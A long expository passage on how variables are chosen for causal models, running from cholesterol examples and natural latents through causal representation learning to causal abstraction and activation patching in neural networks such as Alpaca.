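In the last two rows, the total and heart disease are uncorrelated because two contributions cancel, as they did for the birth control pill and thrombosis. The algorithm then wrongly returns a graph in which heart disease changes LDL or HDL. The first two rows are both faithful, but the graph with the total and the gap has one edge, while the graph with LDL and HDL has two. Choosing the sparser graph would therefore mean choosing the total and the gap as variables.

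More outcomes can reverse this preference. If we add the HDL disease and the LDL disease, the model with LDL and HDL needs four arrows, and the model with the total and the gap needs five. Which variables give the simplest graph depends on what else is in the model.

The column of effects shows a related problem. A model that contains only the total doesn't specify what raising the total means. It could mean raising both kinds equally if we hold the gap fixed, raising HDL if we hold LDL fixed, or raising LDL if we hold HDL fixed. A rule of holding fixed whatever is independent of the total would select the gap here, but an example by Spirtes shows that this rule can fail. If C records whether two fair coins differ, C is independent of each coin separately. We can change C by turning over either coin while holding the other fixed, and the symmetry gives no reason to prefer either choice.

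Data can sometimes narrow the choice of variables. Spirtes notes that when relations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, infinitely many sets of variables satisfy the basic causal assumptions equally well. Non-Gaussian noise is more informative. If two independent coin tosses are each worth +1 or −1, their sum and difference are uncorrelated but not independent, since a sum of 2 forces the difference to be 0. An algorithm can therefore select the tosses over their sum and difference by looking for independent variables. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, use independent components of the data to detect badly defined variables. The approach assumes that the right variables for the system have independent sources of variation.

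### Criteria for a good variable

The philosopher James Woodward has proposed criteria for choosing variables when the aim is to learn what interventions do. He favors variables that have well-defined interventions, can take their values independently of one another, and have stable and specific causal relations.

Total cholesterol fails the requirement of well-defined interventions when the outcome is heart disease. Dong divides this requirement into two parts. The effect of interest must be determinate under an ideal intervention, and the available intervention must allow researchers to identify that effect. Separating the parts is useful because conflicting trials don't always mean that a variable is bad. If one diet also lowered blood pressure, for example, researchers could adjust for that side effect and keep the variable. Adjustment doesn't help with total cholesterol, because holding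 LDL fixed turns an intervention on the total into an intervention on HDL.

Pearl takes a more permissive view in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* He argues that the effect of a variable such as body mass index can be well defined even if nobody specifies how to set the variable to a given value. He grants that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, and that a list of many factors would describe it better. But using such a list makes the effect well defined by changing the variable. The same change for cholesterol would replace the total with LDL and HDL, as Dong also recommends when the ambiguity is too large.

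Independent settability rules out a model that contains LDL, HDL and the total together, because nobody can set them to 150, 50 and 300. It allows the total and LDL, or the total and the gap, because each pair can take any combination of values within physical limits. The criterion excludes redundant variables but doesn't determine which pair to use.

Total cholesterol is a less stable choice of variable than LDL and HDL, because its apparent effect changes with diet in the example while theirs stay the same. LDL and HDL are more specific if we also study the diseases that only one of them causes. If heart disease is the only outcome, the gap between LDL and HDL is more specific, because it accounts for the whole effect by itself.

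These criteria can conflict with practical needs. Coarse variables often apply more widely and are easier to measure, so Dong would keep one if its ambiguity is tolerable. Biodiversity, for example, can count as a cause of an ecosystem's stability if we compare only ecosystems whose species interact in similar ways. Greene (2020), in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, argues that Woodward's criteria are hard to apply to the concepts social scientists use. Dong's example of race shows one reason. People disagree about whether race is biological, social or both, so they also disagree about what an intervention on it would change.

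Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give more practical advice, mainly for deciding what caused a particular event. They first consider how many variables to include, and suggest that a model is large enough when adding more no longer changes the answer. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. A model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke treats the two throws alike, so both count as causes. When variables for whose rock hit the bottle are added, only Suzy's throw counts as a cause. By the same test, a model with only total cholesterol and heart disease is too small, because adding LDL and HDL changes the answer.

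A variable's values also need enough detail for the effect being explained. If a stuck door opens only with a hard push, "hard push or not" is enough to explain whether it opens. But if any push sets off an alarm, the variable must also distinguish a gentle push from none. Similarly, a medium total cholesterol value combines two states of the blood that affect heart disease differently, though this wouldn't matter for a disease that depended only on the total.

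Their last piece of advice is to avoid logically related variables, such as whether Martha said "hello" and whether she said it loudly. The total is logically related to its two parts, so a model should not include all three. Their advice as a whole supports replacing the total with LDL and HDL, but it would equally support using the total and the gap.

Checking a variable against a more detailed one can also lead to a regress. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* observes that many arrangements of atoms produce the same LDL and HDL levels. We treat these levels as good variables because the differences between the arrangements don't matter for heart disease, but that judgement relies on a lower-level model whose variables also need justifying. The post proposes that the regress stops at physics or, for a computer program, at the computation itself. The problem matters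 in practice. Drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks, so HDL may need splitting in turn, or may not be a cause at all.

### Variables chosen for a purpose

One response is that the choice of variables depends on what the modeller wants to know. Halpern and Hitchcock consider the choice partly subjective and hold that no set of variables is uniquely correct. After a serious traffic accident, an engineer may blame the design of the road, a sociologist the nearby pub, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each answer can be right in a model with suitable variables.

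This doesn't make causation a matter of opinion, because once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions, and experiments can in principle test them. Spirtes's examples support this view, because two people can use different variables, agree on every fact about the particles and both be right. The second version of the cholesterol example also supports it, because total cholesterol is a suitable variable for one disease but not for another, so whether a variable is good depends on the outcome being studied.

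People may choose whatever variables give them the answer they want. A lawyer who blames faulty brakes, for instance, could leave out everything else. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the other side can attack such a model for making wrong or misleading predictions, or for reaching a verdict that changes when someone adds a relevant variable. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) similarly holds that modellers must justify their variables, though much is left to their judgement. These checks would expose a model that relied on total cholesterol alone, but they are less useful for choosing between two models that both predict every intervention correctly.

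People with different aims often end up with the same concepts, which is harder for this view to explain. Children can learn a word from a few examples, which suggests that they had already singled out the likely meanings. Separately trained neural networks also develop similar internal representations. Shared needs and senses could explain some of this agreement, at least among people. But we would also expect it if some variables stood out to anyone who modelled the same world well.

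### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, try to make that idea precise. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with latent variables, meaning variables that nobody observes directly, but their latent variables may differ. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

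- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature is their main example. In a gas at equilibrium, we can determine the temperature almost exactly from any sizeable portion, so temperature satisfies redundancy. It also satisfies mediation, because once we know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one portion gives us almost no information about the motion in a distant portion.

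The central theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose M satisfies mediation and N satisfies redundancy, so that N can be calculated as f(X₁) or as g(X₂). For any fixed value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. But both equal N, and two independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary. N therefore has a single value for each value of M.

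The theorem implies that any two natural latent variables determine each other, so they carry the same information under different labels. It also implies that Bob's latent variables determine Alice's natural one if his satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, or he could use X₂. The guarantee must hold in both cases, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine Alice's variable, which is the redundancy condition.

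If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always reveals which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines which side came up more often to within about 0.12 bits.

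Suppose two blood samples are taken from the same person a day apart, the person's cholesterol levels are steady, and each sample reveals LDL and HDL accurately. Either sample then reveals the total, so the total satisfies redundancy. But it fails mediation, because among people with a total of 200, an LDL of 150 in the first sample still predicts an LDL of about 150 in the second. LDL and HDL together satisfy both conditions, so the theory gives a reason to reject the total that does not depend on anyone's interest in heart disease.

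However, the theorem gives no reason to prefer LDL and HDL to their total and the gap between them. Each pair determines the other, so both are natural, and under the theorem they count as the same latent variable. That variable is unique only up to relabelling, which leaves open the choice that changed the learned graphs. A defender could single out LDL by using other observables, such as two tests that respond only to LDL, but the answer would then depend on which tests we compare.

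Wentworth and Lorell state explicitly that the agents must agree on the observables and on how to divide them. The division also affects how much the theorem guarantees. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, treating each roll as a separate observable gives a poor bound on the error, while grouping them into the first 500 and the last 500 gives a much better one.

Some systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ share a quantity that can be calculated from either one alone, and are independent once that quantity is known. Spirtes's mixtures C and D have a correlation of 0.8, but if they are Gaussian, they share no such quantity. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting natural latents to be approximate, as temperature is. Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem ensures only that Bob could calculate it from his own variables, not that he has a separate concept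 for it. Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that many minds will converge on natural latents is an intuition, based on the idea that systems with limited capacity would benefit from storing only the information that links one part of the world to another.

The most serious gap for causal models is that neither condition involves interventions. Suppose two laboratories accurately measure the same blood sample, and each reports only total cholesterol. Either report determines the total, and the reports are independent given it, so the total is an exact natural latent over the two reports. But setting the total to 200 has no single effect on heart disease. If the laboratories reported LDL and HDL separately, those would replace the total as the latent, but someone would first have to decide that the laboratories should measure them.

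## El Niño and other variables learned from raw measurements

During an El Niño, the surface of the eastern Pacific near the equator becomes unusually warm, which affects weather around the world. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration defines the event as a three-month average temperature more than 0.5°C above normal in one region of the ocean. Scientists chose the region and the threshold, so El Niño could be an arbitrary convention. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) tested whether an algorithm would arrive at the same variable from maps of wind and temperature, with no record of when past El Niños occurred.

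### Grouping maps by what they predict

The data covered a band of the Pacific around the equator from 1979 to 2014. They were smoothed over a week and formed 13,140 pairs of maps, one of the wind and one of the sea temperature, each with 9 × 55 grid points. A causal graph with a node for each grid point would need 495 nodes per map, more than most people would want.

The method, causal feature learning, groups wind maps by the temperatures they predict, however different the winds look. It has four steps:

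- Train a neural network to predict each temperature map from the wind map of the same week.
- Cluster the predictions into four groups. These are the four states of a new wind variable.
- For each temperature map, estimate how common similar maps are in each wind state, which gives four numbers.
- Cluster the temperature maps by these numbers, which gives the four states of a new temperature variable.

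One temperature state matched El Niño and another matched La Niña, its cold counterpart. The official region was more than 0.5°C warmer than normal in about 75% of the weeks in the El Niño state, and more than 0.5°C colder than normal in about 85% of the weeks in the La Niña state. The table shows how often each temperature state occurred with each wind state. "Cold" and "warm" refer to the waters off the American coast.

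| Wind, compared with the average | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| More westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| More easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| More easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

El Niño occurred only with unusually westerly winds, which fits the accepted explanation. Winds from the east normally push surface water westwards and draw cold water up off South America, and the eastern Pacific warms when those winds weaken.

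Ordinary clustering, which groups maps that look alike, separated El Niño and La Niña poorly even with 16 groups. When Chalupka and colleagues shuffled the weeks so that winds no longer matched temperatures, all four wind states predicted the same temperatures and no temperature state matched El Niño. The two events therefore seem to stand out because of their relation to the wind. The choice of four states was arbitrary, but adding more mostly subdivided the El Niño and La Niña groups. The researchers still chose the region, the measurements and which variable to treat as the cause.

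### The observational and causal partitions

Wind maps that predict the same temperatures need not have the same effect on temperature. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, therefore define two ways of dividing the raw states of a cause X. The observational partition puts x₁ and x₂ in the same class if

P(Y | x₁) = P(Y | x₂)

for every value of the outcome Y. The causal partition does so if

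P(Y | do(X = x₁)) = P(Y | do(X = x₂)).

The causal classes become the values of the new variable, so choosing the outcome Y determines the variable. Setting it to a given value has the same effect on Y whichever raw state one uses. Total cholesterol lacked this property in the first example by Spirtes and Scheines, where each of the four combinations of LDL and HDL forms its own class. In their second example, the causal classes are exactly the three levels of total cholesterol.

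*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) illustrates the difference between the partitions with images that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. Seeing a horizontal bar makes a certain behaviour more likely. The vertical bar has no effect on the behaviour, but a hidden cause both puts it in the image and makes the behaviour more likely. Suppose the behaviour has a baseline probability of 10%, the horizontal bar adds 30 percentage points, and the hidden cause, present half the time, adds 50.

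| Image | Behaviour when the image occurs naturally | Behaviour when an experimenter shows the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 10% | 35% |
| Horizontal bar only | 40% | 65% |
| Vertical bar only | 60% | 35% |
| Both bars | 90% | 65% |

The observational partition has four classes, and the causal partition merges them into two, one with a horizontal bar and one without. According to the causal coarsening theorem, for all but a measure-zero set of probability distributions, the causal partition can merge observational classes but never splits one.

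The theorem greatly reduces the number of experiments. There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, but a researcher needs to test only one from each of the four observational classes in this example, and then merge the classes that have the same effect. The researcher still has to repeat each test often enough to estimate a probability. For the Pacific, four interventions on the wind might be enough, and Chalupka and colleagues suggest running them in a climate model. But the theorem does not cover systems with feedback, such as this one, where sea temperature also affects the wind. Their El Niño is therefore a variable in the observational partition, and nobody has yet shown that it belongs in the causal one.

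The exceptions to the theorem resemble failures of faithfulness. If the horizontal bar and the hidden cause each raised the probability of the behaviour by 40 percentage points, an image with only a horizontal bar and an image with only a vertical bar would both predict a 50% chance of the behaviour. They would share an observational class, even though showing the first would produce the behaviour 70% of the time and showing the second would produce it 30% of the time.

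Dismissing such coincidences because they have measure zero would also rule out useful classes, which require many different images to have exactly the same effect. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that this has measure zero too. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, warn that if every raw state has its own effect, every state is its own class and the method simplifies nothing. The theorem avoids the inconsistency because it is stated for a fixed causal partition and a fixed pattern of confounding. It therefore helps people who already have reason to expect a few classes, as climate scientists do, but it doesn't supply that reason.

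Another problem is assigning new images to classes. In a test with the bar images, Chalupka and colleagues trained a neural network on the causal labels and used it to edit images so that their effect would change. Almost 40% of the first edits failed. After twenty rounds of testing edited images and retraining the network, about 6% failed.

Causal feature learning produces one cause variable and one effect variable, each with several states. Sometimes the cause can be split into separate variables. In a simulation with neurons, horizontal bars triggered a pulse and vertical bars triggered a rhythm, so the presence of each type of bar could be its own variable. However, Chalupka and colleagues note that almost no systems allow such a split. Finding several variables and the graph that connects them requires stronger assumptions.

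### Why one dataset cannot fix the variables

Causal representation learning assumes that a set of unobserved variables Z, connected by a causal graph, generates the measurements X through an unknown mixing function g, so that X = g(Z). For a photograph, Z might contain the positions of objects and the direction of the light, while X contains the pixels. The task is to recover Z and its graph from X.

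Observational data from a single setting cannot do this. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. For any angle θ, define

- A = cos θ · Z₁ − sin θ · Z₂
- B = sin θ · Z₁ + cos θ · Z₂

A and B both have variance cos² θ + sin² θ = 1. Their covariance is cos θ · sin θ − sin θ · cos θ = 0, and since they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. They therefore have the same distribution as Z₁ and Z₂. A, B and a mixing function that undoes the rotation and then applies g explain the measurements as well as Z₁, Z₂ and g do. At 45 degrees, A and B are the difference and sum of the original variables, apart from their scale. The distribution of the measurements is the same for every angle, so more data cannot determine which pair of variables is the original one.

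The problem does not arise for non-Gaussian variables if the mixing is linear, as the sum and difference of two coin tosses showed. It does arise if the mixing can be any smooth function. One can stretch the scale of each continuous variable until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and undo the stretching. The new variables are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones.

The ambiguity also remains when the hidden variables are causally related. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) shows that when all the relations are linear, observational covariances can always be explained by independent hidden variables, whatever the true graph is.

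### One intervention for each hidden variable

Suppose a second dataset comes from a setting where something has raised the variance of Z₁ to 4 and left Z₂ unchanged. With a 45-degree rotation, the variances of A and B have both risen to 2.5, and their correlation is 0.6. If we know that the hidden variables are independent and that only one of them changed, we can rule out the rotation.

If the hidden variables may affect one another, one intervention is not enough. In an example by Squires and colleagues, Z₁ = −Z₂ + E, where E is noise, and the measurements are

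- X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ = −2E + 4Z₂
- X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂ = 2E − 3Z₂

The right-hand expressions describe a rival model whose hidden variables, E and Z₂, are independent. An intervention that changes the variance of Z₂ fits both models equally well. An intervention that removes the dependence of Z₁ on Z₂ would distinguish them. In the true model, it reduces the contribution of Z₂ to X₁ from 4Z₂ to 2Z₂, but in the rival model no change to E could produce this reduction.

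Squires and colleagues prove that this works in general for linear relations and linear mixing, if there are at least as many measurements as hidden variables. Observational data and one perfect intervention on each hidden variable determine the graph, its coefficients and the mixing, except for the labels and units of the variables. A perfect intervention cuts the variable off from its causes but may leave it random. The target of each intervention need not be known in advance, because it can be identified from the data. With fewer interventions, the data can fit more than one graph. Soft interventions determine only which variables lie upstream of which, not which of the upstream variables are direct causes.

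The proof also gives an algorithm, which compares the inverse covariance matrix of the measurements with and without an intervention. The difference between the two matrices depends only on the targeted variable and its parents. It has rank one if the variable has no parents and rank two otherwise. The algorithm can therefore find the variables without parents, remove their contribution and continue down the graph.

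*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the result to systems with more hidden variables than measurements. It shows that one perfect intervention per variable is still enough if the noise is non-Gaussian, but that covariances alone are no longer enough.

### Nonlinear mixing, environments and time

When the mixing is nonlinear, the usual goal is for each learned variable to be an invertible function of exactly one true variable. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this component-wise identifiability. A learned variable could then be the cube of the temperature, but not a mixture of temperature and humidity. A weaker goal, block identifiability, allows variables within a group to remain mixed with one another but not with variables outside it.

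The table summarises typical results. All of them need further technical conditions.

| Data | Main assumptions | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| One observational dataset | Independent Gaussian variables | Any rotation, as well as labels and units |
| One perfect intervention per variable | Linear relations and mixing | Labels and units |
| Two perfect interventions per variable | Smooth, invertible mixing | Labels and an invertible rescaling of each variable |
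| Several environments | Variables independent within each environment, with distributions that differ enough between environments | Labels and an invertible rescaling of each variable |
| Time series | Each variable depends on the past in a sufficiently different way, and not on the others' present values | Labels and an invertible rescaling of each variable |
| Sparse changes | Each change affects only a few variables | Mixing among variables that always change together |

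*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) includes the result with two interventions per variable in its review of the field. The result also requires observations made without an intervention.

Data collected over time help for a similar reason to interventions. Suppose that each week Z₁ keeps 90% of its previous value and Z₂ keeps 20%, with new independent noise added to each. After a 45-degree rotation, A and B would each depend on the previous values of both A and B, so the original variables are the only pair that evolve separately. If Z₁ and Z₂ both kept 90%, the rotation would again be undetectable.

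The last row relies on the sparse mechanism shift principle, which *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (2025) describes as the principle that an intervention changes only a small part of a causal system. If some changes affect Z₁ and Z₂ together and others affect Z₂ and Z₃, their overlap can single out Z₂. But if Z₁ and Z₂ always change together, the changes can't be used to tell them apart.

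### A Bayesian method for survey data

These theorems generally assume unlimited data. Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, developed a method for limited data from several environments and applied it to opinion surveys. The measurements are people's answers, the hidden variables are their values or circumstances, and each country is an environment. The model makes these assumptions:

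- Each hidden variable has a few levels. The researchers choose the number of variables and levels.
- The hidden variables affect the answers in the same way everywhere. Each variable adds an amount proportional to its level to the expected answer, and individual answers vary around this with Gaussian noise.
- Countries share the same causal mechanisms, except where soft interventions have altered some of them. The method has to infer which mechanisms differ in which countries.
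- Such differences are rare. Before seeing the data, the model expects a given mechanism to differ in about 10% of countries.
- Each difference is large enough to detect. The model excludes changes below a set size.

The assumption that differences are rare makes it possible to infer the direction of the arrows. Suppose A causes B, both are yes-or-no variables, and B matches A 90% of the time. In one country, half the people have A = 1, and in another 80% do. If the arrow runs from A to B, only the distribution of A differs between the countries. If the arrow runs from B to A, both the share of people with B = 1 (50% versus 74%) and the probability of A = 1 given B = 1 (90% versus 97%) differ. The assumption therefore favors the arrow from A to B, which requires only one difference.

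The graph always contains an arrow from each variable to every later one, so the method mainly has to learn the order of the concepts. Weak arrows can be ignored afterwards. Each possible order forms a separate peak of probability, and ordinary samplers tend to get stuck on one peak. Garg and colleagues instead follow many candidate solutions at once. They give the data little weight at first and gradually increase that weight, while discarding poor candidates, copying good ones and varying them at random. The result is a weighted set of solutions, which shows how uncertain the answer is.

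The first test used ten simulated datasets, each with three hidden variables, nine measurements and 12 environments. The method had an error of 26% in identifying which mechanisms had changed, compared with 34% for two other sampling methods and 61% for a faster approximation. But only nine of the 36 mechanisms had changed, so an answer of "no changes anywhere" would have had an error of 25%, slightly less than the method's. The method was better than the alternatives at putting the variables in the right order, though it did not always succeed. Removing the minimum size for changes raised the error in identifying changed mechanisms to 55%, even though it improved the model's predictions of the answers.

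The main application used 85,851 responses to 37 questions from the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022. With three variables of three levels each, fitting took about nine hours. Garg and colleagues named the variables after the questions they influenced most:

- Economic hardship
- Demographics, mainly age and marital status
- Cultural conservatism, which covered religion, work ethic and the role of men in the workplace

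The method had no information about how the survey grouped its questions, yet the hardship and conservatism variables resemble the two axes of a map that political scientists already use to compare cultures. Hardship and demographics both had strong arrows to conservatism, while the arrow from hardship to demographics was negligible.

The evidence for the variables is better than the evidence for the causal arrows between them. The same three concepts appeared without the assumption that changes are rare, but the order of the variables depends on that assumption, and the inferred changes were only mildly sparse. Nobody has checked the result by intervening on a country's conservatism. The number of variables also matters, because with only two, demographics and conservatism merged.

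On US opinion surveys, with regions and types of settlement as environments, the method found little more than the familiar division between left and right. For a test with known interventions, Garg and colleagues had a language model invent respondents, shift their views on one of five topics, and answer 27 questions as each respondent. They gave the method 11,000 of these responses in 11 unlabelled groups. It correctly found that views on regulation strongly affect views on poverty, and it found almost no effects involving trade, which was also correct. But it spread party loyalty over three variables, and it placed the regulation variable before the party variable, although the known interventions showed that party affects views on regulation. Garg and colleagues regard the graph as broadly correct but say that this mixing makes the relations involving party hard to interpret.

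### Whose variables, and whose interventions?

All the identifiability theorems assume a true set of hidden variables and show when data can recover it. They do not show that there is only one such set. For example, if some cholesterol drugs changed only LDL and others only HDL, the algorithm by Squires and colleagues would return LDL and HDL. If some drugs instead changed only the total of the two and others only the difference between them, it would return the total and the difference. Each answer would be right for its own set of drugs, so the variables the algorithm returns depend on the interventions.

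Squires and colleagues aim to find variables that interventions can change separately. This is a reasonable standard for a doctor who wants to know what each drug does, and it is close to Woodward's requirement that variables be independently settable. It also provides a reason to prefer one answer over another, which was missing in the rotation problem. But the variables then depend on which interventions are available, so anyone who claims to have found "the" variables of a system needs to argue that those interventions are the relevant ones.

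Suitable interventions are also hard to obtain. Garg and colleagues point out that most theoretical work assumes perfect interventions on single variables, whereas real ones are usually imperfect and affect several variables at once. Researchers can respond by selecting interventions. In cell biology, Squires and colleagues suggest keeping only small molecules with selective effects, and they provide a statistical test of whether each intervention has a single target. Researchers can also accept a weaker result, such as groups of variables that remain mixed, or a range of solutions like the one the Bayesian method produces.

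Sample size is a separate obstacle. Squires and colleagues fitted their model to data from 90,000 lung cancer cells with mutations in one gene, then tested whether their method could recover the fitted model from artificial data generated by it. It could, but these tests used between one million and 100 million samples. Li, Sun and colleagues observe that the field has concentrated on theory, and in their own experiments the benefit of causal assumptions depended strongly on the task used to train the model.

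Interventions are much less scarce in a computer simulation or a neural network, where researchers can set any internal value and rerun the system. They still have to decide which combinations of those values to treat as variables.

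## Matching a causal model to a language model's activations

A trained neural network is already a structural causal model. Its variables are the activations, and each has a known equation that computes it from the layer before. It has no noise terms, because the input determines every later activation. Researchers can intervene on the network freely. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, contrast this freedom with the study of brains and note that only computing power limits such experiments.

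This causal model is complete, but it has too many variables to be a useful explanation. Researchers therefore propose a model with a few meaningful variables, such as "the price is above the lower limit", and then search the activations for something that plays the role of each one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

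Causal abstraction is the relation that should hold between the two models. Let τ be a map that translates the network's activations into values of the coarse model's variables, and write N(x; i) for the state of the network on input x under intervention i. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define the coarse model C as an abstraction of N if

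τ(N(x; i)) = C(τ(x); τ(i))

for every input and every intervention that has a counterpart in C. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and intervening on the coarse model. Total cholesterol failed a requirement of this kind, because its effect depended on the diet that changed it.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, also known as activation patching. They run the network on a "source" input and record part of its activations. They then run it on a "base" input and overwrite the same part with the recorded values. They make the corresponding swap in the coarse model and compare its output with the network's.

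*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and then adds z. Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 (sum 6) and the source input 4, 6, 9 (sum 19). In the coarse model, copying x + y from source to base gives 10 + 3 = 13. If a group of neurons stores x + y, copying their activations should make the network output 13 as well. Any other output would suggest that the neurons store something else.

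| What the copied activations store | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| x + y | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| x + z | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| y + z | 15 + 1 = 16 |
| x + y + z | 19 |

The first row shows the advantage of an interchange intervention over a probe, which is a small model trained to predict a quantity from the activations. A probe may predict x + y perfectly from neurons that have no influence on the output, but an interchange intervention on those neurons would leave the output at 6.

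Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the coarse model give the same output, measured over many pairs of base and source inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures it in each layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, as the network adds three numbers between 1 and 10. The hypotheses include one for each pair of numbers the network might add first, and one in which it has already added all three. Different hypotheses may fit different layers, and some fit only partly.

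### Distributed alignment search

Early studies assumed that each coarse variable has its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show how this can fail, using a tiny network that should output "true" only if its inputs x₁ and x₂ are both 1. It has two neurons:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1, giving a sum of 1.88. The coarse model has one variable for each input and combines them with "and".

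The guess that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second is wrong, although it fails on only one of the 16 pairs of base and source. In that pair, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying the first variable from the source makes both inputs true in the coarse model, so it predicts "true". In the network, copying h₁ changes it to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 gives "false". The interchange accuracy is 94%, compared with 75% for predicting "false" every time.

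The two neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, the first coordinate equals x₁ and the second equals x₂. We can then swap the first coordinate, reapply the 20-degree rotation and run the rest of the network. Now all 16 pairs agree with the coarse model.

Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation, R, by gradient descent. For a variable that occupies k dimensions, it replaces the base activations with

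R⁻¹(first k coordinates of R·h_source, remaining coordinates of R·h_base)

and adjusts R until the network's outputs match the coarse model's predictions as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. The variable ends up in a subspace that may involve every neuron in the layer. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the method needs a hypothesis about the variables before it starts.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first applied the method to a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true while A, B, C, C is false. The hypothesized causal model had one variable per pair, representing whether that pair matches. The learned rotation reached an interchange accuracy of 100% in the first hidden layer, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search. These figures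 come from the same examples used to learn the rotation.

They then looked for the first object's identity in the subspace for "the first pair matches". Accuracy stayed at chance, about 50%, so the network seemed to store the relation itself. The same check gave a different result for BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT had been trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether one word implies the other reached 100% accuracy in the original test, but a second rotation could split its subspace into one part for each word, with an accuracy of 97% to 98%. BERT therefore seemed to store the two words there and work out their relation later. The original test could not distinguish these possibilities, even with a perfect score, because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them.

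### The 2023 study of Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. Given a price range and an amount, Alpaca had to answer "yes" if the amount was in the range and "no" otherwise. It answered correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues modified the search so that it also learned how many dimensions each variable needs, which researchers previously had to set by hand.

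They tested four coarse models, each of which would solve the task perfectly. The table shows each model's highest interchange accuracy at any layer and token, and the approximate accuracy of a random rotation.

| Coarse model | What the search looked for | Learned rotation | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Both boundaries | whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | 50% |
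| Midpoint distance | the midpoint of the range | 70% | 60% |
| Bracket identity | the two limits, as a single variable | 72% | 60% |

For example, suppose the base prompt asks whether $4 is between $2 and $6, and the source prompt asks whether $3 is between $5 and $9. The base answer is "yes". In the source, the variable "the amount is above the lower limit" is false, so copying its value into the base run should change the answer to "no".

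The first two models are compatible, because the left-boundary model is the same algorithm with the upper-limit check moved into the final step. Both scored above Alpaca's own accuracy, which is possible because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. The two yes-or-no variables were clearest around layer 10 of 32, at tokens shortly after the amount, and appeared again at the last token before the answer. Each needed only 5% to 10% of the layer's 4,096 dimensions.

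Wu and colleagues also checked whether the learned rotation still worked when they changed the prompts:

- A rotation learned with the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 94% there and 95% with the range $2.51 to $5.51.
- Adding irrelevant text before the instruction left the accuracy for both boundaries at 83%.
- Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" also left it at 83%.

As a control, they ran the search on a LLaMA model with random weights. The search reached up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0% in the robustness checks.

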